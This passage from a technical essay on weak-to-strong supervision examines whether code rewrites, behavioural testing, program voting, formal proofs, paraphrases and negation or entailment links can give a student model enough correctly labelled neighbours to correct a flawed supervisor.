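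Stability can also depend on the software around a model. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) altered the code in real software problems by renaming variables, inserting dead code or restructuring control flow, then gave the problems to coding agents. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two agent programs. All were susceptible to the changes, but to different degrees. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such problems, Qwen was among the most robust models in one agent program and the most brittle in the other. A measurement of the model alone may therefore not hold for the system in which a student works.

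#### Writing specifications

FormalBench, a benchmark by Le-Cong and colleagues, sets a harder task. A model writes a formal specification for a Java program, and a verification tool tries to prove that the program satisfies the specification. The researchers then rewrite the program and repeat the task. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model succeeded on the original program but failed on the rewritten one.

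| Model | Success on originals | Success on rewrites | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% |

The 39.2% flip rate applies only to the tenth of programs on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded. Its overall success rate fell by 1.7 points, so it presumably also succeeded on some rewrites of programs it had failed before. Le-Cong and colleagues also let the models answer with some randomness, so a model might sometimes have failed on a second attempt at the same program. Without measuring how often this happens, we can't say how many flips the rewrites caused. Failing to write a provable specification is also different from changing a verdict on whether the program is correct.

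#### Recognizing equivalence

In early 2025, Laneve and colleagues asked seven chatbots whether a rewritten function was equivalent to the original. They rewrote 11 small programs using copy propagation, constant folding or both. The chatbots failed to recognize equivalent versions in 41% of cases, or 29% when the prompt explained which kinds of rewrite to expect. Accuracy was 76% for constant folding and 69% for copy propagation, but only 49% for the two combined.

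When the researchers mixed in versions with deliberate bugs and gave no explanation, the chatbots identified 93% of the broken versions but only 54% of the equivalent ones. They tended to treat a difference in the code as a difference in behaviour.

EquiBench shows a similar bias on a larger scale, with 2,400 pairs of programs and 17 models released up to January 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Renaming was the easiest category, with a top score of 91.5%. On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini correctly judged 90.5% of the pairs that differed but only 27.5% of those that were equivalent.

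The 90.5% doesn't show that o3-mini notices small bugs, because the differing pairs in that category came from unrelated programs. Li, Wei and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and removed a single synchronization instruction from one program. The model still called the two equivalent, and it made the same mistake when they removed a different instruction. So o3-mini can miss a harmful deletion, in addition to being misled by restructuring that leaves the program correct.

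These models are now old, and correction does not strictly require recognizing equivalence. A student could give two programs the same verdict without being able to explain why they are equivalent. But its consistency would then depend on something other than understanding what the programs do, and might not hold for less familiar rewrites.

### Can training make a student stable without blinding it?

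Training on rewritten code is one way to make a model stable. ContraCode, the method in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, applies 11 automatic transformations to unlabelled programs and trains a model to give versions of the same program similar vectors. *TransformCode* (2023) uses a similar method and also trains the model to give programs with different functions dissimilar vectors. Neither method needs labels from a supervisor, because the rewrites produce the equivalent programs.

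If such training chooses the programs to push apart at random, it may push a sorting function away from a web server but never from a sorting function with one wrong operator. The model learns to ignore renaming, but the training doesn't require it to distinguish the wrong operator from the right one.

*Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) addresses this by adding a hard negative for each program, a generated version that should have a clearly different vector. For a program with vector h, an equivalent version h⁺ and a hard negative h⁻, the penalty is

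−ln [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ ( exp(s(h, hₙ⁺)/τ) + exp(s(h, hₙ⁻)/τ) ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, τ is 0.05, and the sum runs over all programs in the training batch. The small value of τ makes the penalty sensitive to slight differences. Suppose, ignoring the other programs in the batch, that the equivalent version has a similarity of 0.93 and a faulty near-copy has 0.98. The penalty is then about 1.3. If training lowers the near-copy's similarity to 0.83, the penalty falls to about 0.13.

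Training on rewrites alone can dull a model's sensitivity to real bugs if the list contains an unsafe rule. A model trained to treat the two midpoint formulas alike in Java would learn to ignore the overflow. Dead-code rewrites might do subtler harm, since they reward a model for ignoring added lines, and many security fixes consist of added lines. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in image models, where training for stability under pixel changes made models overlook changes that turned one digit into another.

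There is little direct evidence for code, and it shows no clear effect. ContraBERT, which trains on altered copies of code, did about as badly as CodeBERT in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, but CodeBERT already had little sensitivity, so any loss from this training would have been small.

A tool can make the student's labels stable without training by converting every program to a standard form before the student reads it, for instance by giving all variables standard names. Every renamed copy then looks identical to the student, so it gets the same label. Laneve and colleagues suggest using their simplification rules this way. But names often reveal what the programmer intended, so a student that never sees them may find it harder to notice that the code does something else.

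Some code leaves little to standardize or rewrite. *SemRep* (2026), which trains models on semantics-preserving rewrites, tests robustness on only one of its two benchmarks because the programs in the other consist mainly of calls to PyTorch, a machine learning library. For such programs, a neighbourhood built from a fixed list of rewrites would be small.

Hard negatives, like safe rewrites, can come from a procedure instead of a supervisor. Yang and colleagues, for instance, made small changes to programs that always alter the output on a chosen input. If the specification permits that input and accepts only one answer for it, at most one of the two versions can be correct. A student can then be told that the versions shouldn't both be called correct, but not which one is faulty, and finding that out requires running the code.

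## Can running the code supply better neighbours?

No rewrite on the earlier list turns a recursive Fibonacci program into one that uses a loop, but the two programs return the same numbers. A behavioural neighbourhood links programs by what they return. For a given task, we choose test inputs x₁, …, xₘ, and two programs written for that task are neighbours if

P(xⱼ) = P′(xⱼ) for every test input xⱼ.

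The relation is symmetric and doesn't depend on how the code looks or on knowing the right outputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, prefer it to distance between vectors, which may barely change when a comparison operator is changed.

Behavioural links may connect a program to correctly labelled neighbours that rewrites can't reach. For example, the function that should add the numbers from 1 to n might stop one step early, and another programmer might write the formula n(n − 1)/2 instead of the correct n(n + 1)/2. These two faulty functions return the same result for every n, such as 3 for n = 3. A reviewer who overlooks off-by-one errors in loops may still notice the wrong formula and reject it, which gives the faulty loop a correctly labelled neighbour.

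Stability is also easy to arrange. A tool can run the programs, group those with identical outputs, and give each group a single label, so the student doesn't have to recognize equivalent code.

The weak point is label preservation. The number of tests works like the radius of a representation ball: adding tests can only split groups, and with too few tests a correct program and a faulty one end up together. (Tests can also separate two correct programs if a task has several right answers. This removes useful links but doesn't mix labels.)

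### How often do random tests miss a bug?

If two programs disagree on a proportion δ of inputs, the probability that m independent random tests all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)ᵐ.

If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, a thousand random tests will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. A 95% chance of catching it requires about 30,000 tests.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe expect a few hundred tests to be enough in practice, because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. A later experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs for a missile-defence specification. Of the 48 programs that passed all 200 random tests, 21 failed at least once on a million further inputs, and 18 of those failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. A program that fails on 500 inputs in a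 million has a 90% chance of passing 200 tests.

### Searching for a disagreement

Random testing makes no use of the programs' code, although the code often indicates where two programs might differ. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, use symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values and records the conditions that lead down each path. A solver then looks for an input x that satisfies

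x is permitted, x follows the chosen path, and P(x) ≠ P′(x).

To distinguish the two midpoint formulas in the Java binary search, the solver would only need to find permitted values of `lo` and `hi` whose sum overflows, no matter how rarely random tests produce them.

In one example, a program takes up to 13 whole numbers between −9 and 9 and must return the largest product of any non-empty group of them. Ten generated programs all passed the public tests. The solver found that one program returned 0 for the list 0, 0, −1 and another returned 1. Further comparisons sorted the ten into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

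The search has a time limit of 15 seconds for each condition it checks. If it finds no difference within that limit, the method treats the programs as equivalent, so it can miss a bug deep inside a long loop. For pairs with at least one correct program, its results matched the benchmark's labels 88% of the time on average.

Language models can also propose inputs. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) asks a model for an input that separates two programs and then runs both to check, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) first has a model list kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then fill in values. With one Gemini model, choosing programs by their behaviour on these inputs gave 97.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% when the only inputs were the examples in the task description. Changing the rule for counting agreement changed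 accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

This kind of search needs a second program that behaves differently. If every available program has the same bug, the search will find no disagreement.

### Judging outputs instead of programs

Correctness covers every permitted input, so a reviewer who approves a program is making many judgements at once. We can instead label a program P together with a single input x. The pair (P, x) is "right" if the specification accepts the output P(x). A reviewer who misses the faulty loop can still see that 3 is the wrong answer for 1 + 2 + 3.

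These pairs have a neighbourhood in which every label is the same. If two programs return the same output for x, the specification accepts both or neither, whatever the programs do on other inputs. One judgement about an output therefore covers every program that returned it for x.

Combining the judgements into a verdict on the whole program is harder. A single wrong output proves that a program is faulty, but right outputs prove it correct only if they cover all permitted inputs. The checker's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly rejects 1% of right outputs at random, a correct program has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks. Some outputs, such as a weather simulation's, are no easier to judge than the code.

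Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested the idea on database queries. One task was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query makes one list of cat owners' first names and another of dog owners', then returns the names on both. The mistake is hard to see in the code. But if the database contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat, the query returns "Alice", which is clearly wrong because neither student has both pets.

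Their method starts with candidate queries from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and a probability for each. It searches for a small database on which the likely candidates disagree, and asks a person which output is right. It then updates the probabilities:

new probability of a query ∝ old probability × probability of the person's answer if that query is correct.

Say two queries start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the person picks the right output 80% of the time. If the person picks the second query's output, that query's probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

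Eleven students with no computer science degree and no experience of the query language labelled 240 tasks this way, using databases that averaged about eight records. The students picked the right output 72% of the time, and the combined method identified a correct query for 75% of tasks. The experts who had originally labelled the dataset also got 75%, while Codex alone got 59%. Two of the researchers produced the reference answers using the same system, which may favour it slightly. Zhong and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting labels, so the experiment shows that supervision improved, but not that a model learned from it.

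### Letting programs vote

Output agreement can also produce labels without a person. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write both programs and tests with expected outputs. They grouped programs that passed the same tests and scored each group by

number of programs × number of tests they pass.

Two programs that pass three tests score 6 (2 × 3) and beat a single program that passes four, which scores 4 (1 × 4). The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. *UCoder* (2025), which trains a code model without labelled solutions, relies on the same assumption.

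The table compares the accuracy of a typical single program with that of the one chosen by agreement. The first row shows results for an earlier method from AlphaCode, which picks the largest group of programs with matching outputs. Chen and colleagues reproduced it for comparison.

| Method | Benchmark | Single program | Chosen by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode's clustering | HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.1% |
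| Chen and colleagues | HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| Cho and colleagues, average of seven models | HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| Cho and colleagues, average of seven models | LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| Launer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 30.8% | 41.2% |

Some of the gain comes from filtering programs before comparing them. Cho and colleagues first discard programs that fail the examples in the task description, whose right answers are known. Without this step, accuracy drops by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, about half of the total gain. Strong models also have less room for improvement. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, behavioural voting beat a cruder vote by 19 to 52 points, but the cruder vote did worse than taking the first valid program. Behavioural voting beat that first program by at most two or three points on HumanEval+ and sometimes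 did a point worse on MBPP+, another set of short Python tasks.

Agreement is more useful when the system may decline to answer. Ravuri and Amarasinghe sampled 100 programs per task from two older models and returned one only if the largest group of agreeing programs was big enough. On LiveCodeBench, the error rate of returned programs fell from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold removed the errors, but the system then answered only 15.6% of tasks. Ravuri and Amarasinghe trace the remaining mistakes to misread task descriptions, which can lead many programs to the same wrong behaviour.

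Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) come closest to weak-to-strong training in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*. They rewarded a small Qwen model for matching the most common outputs, which they used as pseudolabels. The model's average accuracy rose from 30.8% to at most 36.9% on the tasks it trained on. On new tasks, it rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, a gain no larger than the standard errors.

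The vote is the supervisor in this experiment. It was right on 41.2% of tasks, and the student's accuracy stayed below that. Training also reduced the share of tasks for which the model wrote at least one correct program in 64 attempts, from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. Launer and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's programs often agreeing on wrong solutions, which training then rewarded.

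### When independent programs share a bug

Ron and colleagues designed their experiment to measure such agreement. It repeats a 1986 study in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately implement the same specification and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The new study replaced the programmers with coding agents based on 23 models, which wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal.

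If the 48 programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs. The actual number was 429. The 21 programs that failed at all form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of those 121 pairs involved different agents or different languages.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough.

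A behavioural neighbourhood groups these programs together, apart from the correct ones, once the tests include a revealing input. But labelling a group by its size can produce the wrong label. A vote among all 48 programs would always have been right, because 27 never failed. In some sets of three, however, at least two programs had the geometric mistake, and the worst of these sets failed on 419 inputs. On average, voting in threes still cut failures from 387 to 131 per million.

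On a harder specification, most programs might make the same mistake. Voting would then replace the correct minority's answers with wrong ones, as it did for the reviewer who caught only four in ten buggy programs.

### How reliable are human-written tests?

Tests with expected outputs written by people avoid the vote, but they have systematic errors too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500.

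In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct program that used another name crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with a final human check classified 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers classified 34.1% as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable.

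Tests can also be too lenient. The engineers named poor coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Tests that require a particular function name and tests that are missing are both sources of systematic error for a student learning from test results.

Both benchmarks use changes to large software projects, where the description and the tests were never meant to match exactly. Short functions are easier to test well, though HumanEval originally had fewer than eight tests per problem, and HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many. A behavioural neighbourhood uses only the tests' inputs, so wrong expected outputs don't affect it. But a test that crashes on an unexpected function name would still put correct programs in different neighbourhoods.

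### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification on every permitted input, including the one in 10,000 that testing would probably miss. It doesn't depend on how many other programs agree. Two programs proved correct for the same specification share a label even if their outputs differ. But the proofs already establish those labels, so they replace the supervisor's judgement of the code instead of giving the student better neighbours.

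Proofs are also hard to obtain, as the low success rates on FormalBench showed. A failed attempt doesn't mean the program is faulty, because the prover may have run out of time.

Someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want. If it requires only that a sorting function return a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. If it treats Java's integers as unlimited, the binary search that overflows can be proved correct. The missile-defence specification doesn't state which of two angles a program should compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changes some outputs once the program allows for rounding, and a prover can't determine which version the writer intended. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) finds that an ambiguous task limits performance however good the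 feedback is.

A specification, especially a short one, may be easier to check than the code. People can also test it on examples, as the students did with the two Alices. But a supervisor who never thinks of very large arrays may overlook them in the specification too, and every proof based on it will then contain the same mistake.

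## Do paraphrases of a factual claim make a usable neighbourhood?

We can't run a factual claim on test inputs, so its neighbourhood has to rely more on rewording than a program's does. A paraphrase that keeps the claim's meaning also keeps its label, as a proved rewrite does for a program. But English has no comparable set of proved rules. In practice a language model writes the paraphrases, and some of them change the meaning.

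### What a paraphrase has to keep

Each failed paraphrase in the table stays on topic and reuses most of the words, but turns a true claim into a false one.

| Detail | True claim | Failed paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Most mammals give birth to live young | All mammals give birth to live young |
| Date | The Berlin Wall had fallen by 1990 | The Berlin Wall fell in 1990 |
| Unit | A marathon is about 26 miles long | A marathon is about 26 kilometres long |
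| Hedge | Light travels about 300,000 km in a second | Light travels exactly 300,000 km in a second |
| Scope of negation | Not every bird can fly | Every bird is unable to fly |
| Reference of a name | Georgia borders Russia (the country) | The US state of Georgia borders Russia |
| Time of utterance | Barack Obama is the US president (written in 2015) | The US president is Barack Obama (written in 2026) |

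The last paraphrase would have been fine in 2015. To keep the claim true in 2026, the paraphraser has to add the date and change the tense: "In 2015, Barack Obama was the US president."

Adding "about" to a correct figure leaves a claim true, but it can also make a claim with a slightly wrong figure true. A marathon is 42.195 km long, so "exactly 42 km" is false and "about 42 km" is true. Because the theory treats each true class separately, a paraphraser that often hedges could preserve the labels of nearly all true claims and still damage the neighbourhoods of false ones by making some of their paraphrases true.

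### How often machine paraphrases change the meaning

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, told a language model to rewrite claims from scientific papers without changing the facts. Four researchers judged whether 282 of the rewritten claims kept their meaning by asking whether any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. By this test, changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" alters the meaning, but calling a method "fantastic" does not.

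| Instruction to the rewriting model | Judgements that the meaning survived |
|---|---|
| Insert one decorative word | 90.0% |
| Insert one hedging word | 84.5% |
| Use a more cautious tone | 78.1% |
| Make the claim more impressive to reviewers | 74.5% |

The two middle figures are probably too high for the full set of rewrites, because for these instructions Wu and colleagues sampled only rewrites that didn't add a hedge just before a number or comparison. This excluded about a quarter of the rewrites. The annotators' judgements also varied a lot. One saw a change of meaning in 5% of cases and another in 33%.

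Plain paraphrasing seems safer than these stylistic rewrites. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 of 400 machine paraphrases of questions (3.25%) contained different numbers from the original, despite an instruction to preserve every number. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as replacing "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3". But comparing numbers misses errors such as a changed quantifier or a misplaced negation.

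Filtering helps ensure that paraphrases keep the original meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discarded any paraphrase of a question that failed either of two language-model checks, one of which tested whether the two versions entailed each other. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

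These studies measure changes of meaning, which do not always reverse a truth value. But even a small rate of reversals can rule out the guarantee of Wei and colleagues, which counts a claim against μ if any of its permitted paraphrases changes its truth value. If each paraphrase does so independently with probability 2%, about 18% of claims with ten paraphrases will have at least one that does, and the guarantee allows at most 4.2%. The average-case bound of Lang and colleagues is less strict, because only about 2% of a typical neighbourhood has the opposite label.

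### Drift along a chain

One way to enlarge the neighbourhood is to paraphrase a claim, then paraphrase the result, and so on, counting every version as a neighbour of the original. If each step keeps the truth value with probability 0.98 and errors never cancel, the probability that it survives 20 steps is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Suppose each paraphrase has a 2% chance of reversing the claim's truth value, whether the claim is currently true or false. After 35 steps, the probability that no reversal has occurred is below one half. A second reversal restores the original truth value, so the version after 20 steps has that value with a probability of about 0.72. That is probably too optimistic for a claim that starts out true, because a random change to a false claim seldom makes it true. Program rewrites that are proved to preserve behaviour don't have this problem, however many are chained together.

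The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice they aren't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in succession. The models soon alternated between two similar wordings, so that each version resembled the one two steps earlier. Switching between prompts or between models barely disturbed the pattern. Later steps may therefore cause less drift than calculated, but they also add few new neighbours. Wang and colleagues checked meaning by comparing vectors, which could easily miss a changed date.

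Paraphrases seem to preserve meaning less well when the text is longer or is rephrased more times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The wording and the measured meaning both moved away from the original, fastest when three models took turns, and especially after 100 rounds. Mixing models may produce more varied neighbours, but with more drift.

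### Do models answer paraphrases alike?

Even perfect paraphrases are useful only if the student treats them alike. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested this on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Two models each answered about 300 questions from each of ARC's two parts after the other model had reworded them. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, at worst from 84% to 74%. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and ran in a compressed form. Some paraphrases also added or lost information, so the models' sensitivity to wording may not account for the whole drop.

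Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, including larger ones, on filtered paraphrases. The table shows results for four of them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. An automatic grader marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last column gives the share of questions whose wordings did not all receive the same grade.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting grades |
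|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 39.2% |

Paraphrasing hardly changes average accuracy because gains and losses cancel. The models chose the most likely word at each step, so random sampling doesn't explain the conflicting answers. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering, but no model was fully consistent.

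These rates are high enough to matter for the theory, though not always fatal. All four are below 40%, the most generous limit on non-robust examples that the bound of Lang and colleagues gave earlier for a supervisor with an error rate of 10%. At an error rate of 30%, the same limit falls to 20%, just below GPT-4.1's rate of conflicting grades. (The comparison is rough, because answering a question is a different task from labelling a claim.)

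The experiment by Wu and colleagues is closer to a student's real task, because their models judged whether a table or figure supported a claim. Rewriting the claim reversed fewer than 15% of the verdicts in most tests. For Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest of the 11 models, the rate was between 2% and 12%. Some of these reversals may be noise, since each verdict was the majority of ten sampled answers. Others may be justified. All 11 models were more likely to accept a claim when it was written in a more cautious tone, which is reasonable if the cautious version claims less. The models were also given the evidence, so the test doesn't show how stable their verdicts are when they rely on memory.

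Deliberately searching for troublesome wordings finds more failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that make other models answer wrongly. Stronger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still failed on the worst one. These worst-case failures matter most for Wei and colleagues' version of the theory, which counts a student as inconsistent at an example if any permitted alteration changes its answer.

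### Does the truth signal survive unfamiliar wording?

The truth directions described earlier can help a student correct its supervisor only if they still separate true claims from false ones when the claims are reworded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*.

The study tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on true and false statements from four datasets. The researchers altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or inverting their word order in the style of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). To measure how well each model separated true from false, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on its activations. They also asked the model directly whether each statement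 was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

The score for each method is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. On the simplest dataset, all three methods scored at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B on unaltered statements. Scores fell for every method on every dataset as the statements became less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured by how low a probability the model assigned to the wording. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

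Larger models were not reliably more robust. With the neural network probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost the separation between true and false statements fastest, though larger models did slightly better under direct questioning. On MMLU, scores fell about as quickly for questions the model had originally answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer to one wording did not indicate a more robust representation.

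Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the data, so the drops in score reflect a weaker signal in the activations rather than an old probe's failure to transfer. Negating the statements did not lower the neural network's score on Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the earlier explanation of why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, because people wouldn't normally paraphrase a claim with typos or Yoda's word order. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that natural paraphrases are hard to produce reliably by machine. Their score also describes a whole set of statements, so it doesn't show how often a particular claim and its altered version would get different labels.

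### Missing facts and unfamiliar wordings

A model may answer paraphrases inconsistently because it lacks the fact and guesses, or because it can retrieve the fact only when the wording is familiar. Faghih and colleagues favour the second explanation, since models often answered at least one wording correctly after failing on the original. But guessing can produce the same pattern. A model that guesses correctly 20% of the time, independently for each wording, has a 59% chance of getting at least one of four wordings right.

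Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations more directly in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to a fact. If the model could supply the fact, they counted it as stored. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without that text, with two wordings in each of two directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first concert and, in the other direction, which band played its first concert at that club.

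GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first, and about 11% or 12% when they reasoned. Few of these models' failures are therefore explained by facts they hadn't stored, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

Wording doesn't explain many of the wrong answers either. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions phrased like the source text with more natural ones, and found no significant difference. Obscure facts and reversed questions lowered performance much more. But the tests compared overall performance, so they could miss individual answers flipping in opposite directions, which happened in Faghih and colleagues' results. The study also used only two wordings per fact in each direction.

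The two explanations have different consequences for a student. The theory doesn't require a student to know whether a claim is true. A student that lacks the fact can still learn that two wordings mean the same thing and give them the same label, so the supervisor's correct labels for some wordings can outweigh its mistakes on others. But if the supervisor mislabels most of the wordings, this student has no knowledge of its own to correct those labels.

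If a student judges a claim correctly only in familiar wordings, training it to be consistent across paraphrases could spread the right answer to the unfamiliar ones. It could also spread the wrong answer if most of the paraphrases are unfamiliar.

Training on paraphrases can work. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that small models trained on paraphrased multiple-choice questions became about as robust as larger ones. But the paraphrases must be accurate. If a paraphraser sometimes changes a number, training the student to give both versions the same label teaches it to ignore numbers, the fault Aarnes and Setty found in their small Qwen model.

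### Why film reviews were easier

A careless paraphrase of a film review can leave its label unchanged, because many words in the review express the same sentiment. If "I hated every minute" becomes "I disliked most of it", the review is still negative. But if a paraphrase changes the date in a one-sentence claim, nothing else in the sentence reveals the error.

Checking the paraphrases was also easier for Lang and colleagues, who could discard bad ones with a sentiment classifier that only had to recognize the general tone. A filter for factual claims must detect every detail in the table at the start of this section. It has the advantage of not needing to determine whether the claim is true, but it must test for entailment, one of the most sensitive tasks that Hahn and colleagues measured.

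The supervisors also make mistakes for different reasons. Swapping a keyword can be enough to correct the film rule. But a rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains disagrees with the correct claim itself, and may well reject it in any wording. The student would then need links to different claims that the rater gets right.

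## Can negation and entailment link the claims a supervisor gets wrong to those it gets right?

A rater who wrongly accepts one claim may correctly reject something that follows from it. To use such pairs, we have to extend the idea of a neighbour from "has the same label" to "has a label that a known rule fixes". Links of this kind are signed relations. If a true claim has the label +1 and a false one −1, a link with sign s between claims a and b means that

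y(b) = s × y(a),

where y is the true label. A paraphrase has sign +1 and a negation has sign −1.

### Making negation an ordinary neighbour relation

The theories of correction need neighbours with equal labels, but a change of bookkeeping is enough to bring negation within their scope. (The construction is an addition made here, and neither Lang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues propose it.)

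We can give each claim a polarity mark, so that (a, +) asserts that a is true and (a, −) asserts that a is false. The label of a marked claim is the mark multiplied by y(a), so it is +1 when the assertion is right. We then link (a, +) to (not-a, −), and (a, −) to (not-a, +). For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" marked + is a neighbour of "The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1989" marked −, and both assertions are right. This relation is symmetric and preserves the label. A student is stable on the relation when it gives a claim and its negation opposite truth values.

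The marks also merge the true claims and the false claims into one class, the right assertions. Every claim appears in it exactly once, with a plus if it is true and a minus if it is false. The supervisor's error rate α on this class is therefore its overall error rate. If a supervisor accepts 60% of false claims but judges most claims correctly, its α no longer exceeds the limit of 1/2.

The mistakes still need links to correct labels, and negation rarely supplies them. A rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will accept that claim and reject its negation. Both labels are wrong, so negation links one mistake to another, as does renaming the variables in a faulty function. Negation helps only when the rater labels a claim and its negation inconsistently, perhaps after misreading a double negative.

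The negation must also be true exactly when the original claim is false. "All birds can fly" and "No birds can fly" are both false, so neither is the negation of the other.

### Why entailment does not reduce to the same trick

Claim a entails claim b if b is true in every situation where a is true. The table shows which combinations of truth values each relation allows.

| a | b | Paraphrase | Negation | a entails b | a and b exclude each other |
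|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | no | yes | no |
| true | false | no | yes | no | yes |
| false | true | no | yes | yes | yes |
| false | false | yes | no | yes | yes |

If one claim's label determines the other's, only two of the four combinations of labels are possible. Entailment allows three, so no choice of polarity marks can turn it into a relation between claims with equal labels. Keeping only the entailments whose two claims share a label would require knowing the labels. The expansion theorems therefore don't cover entailment. They also don't cover exclusion, the relation between "The Wall fell in 1988" and "The Wall fell in 1990".

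When a entails b, we can still infer that b is true if a is true, and that a is false if b is false. A true consequence doesn't prove the claim, because Rex can be a dog without being a spaniel. Entailment can therefore correct the supervisor when it accepts a false claim but rejects a consequence of that claim, or when it rejects a true claim but accepts something that entails it.

The counting is similar to that for the film reviews. Suppose a rater wrongly accepts one claim and correctly rejects three of its consequences, and a student that accepts a claim must also accept its consequences. If the student accepts this claim, it disagrees with the rater three times. If it rejects the claim, it can reject the consequences too and disagree only once. The student that best fits the rater's labels therefore rejects the claim and is right about all four statements.

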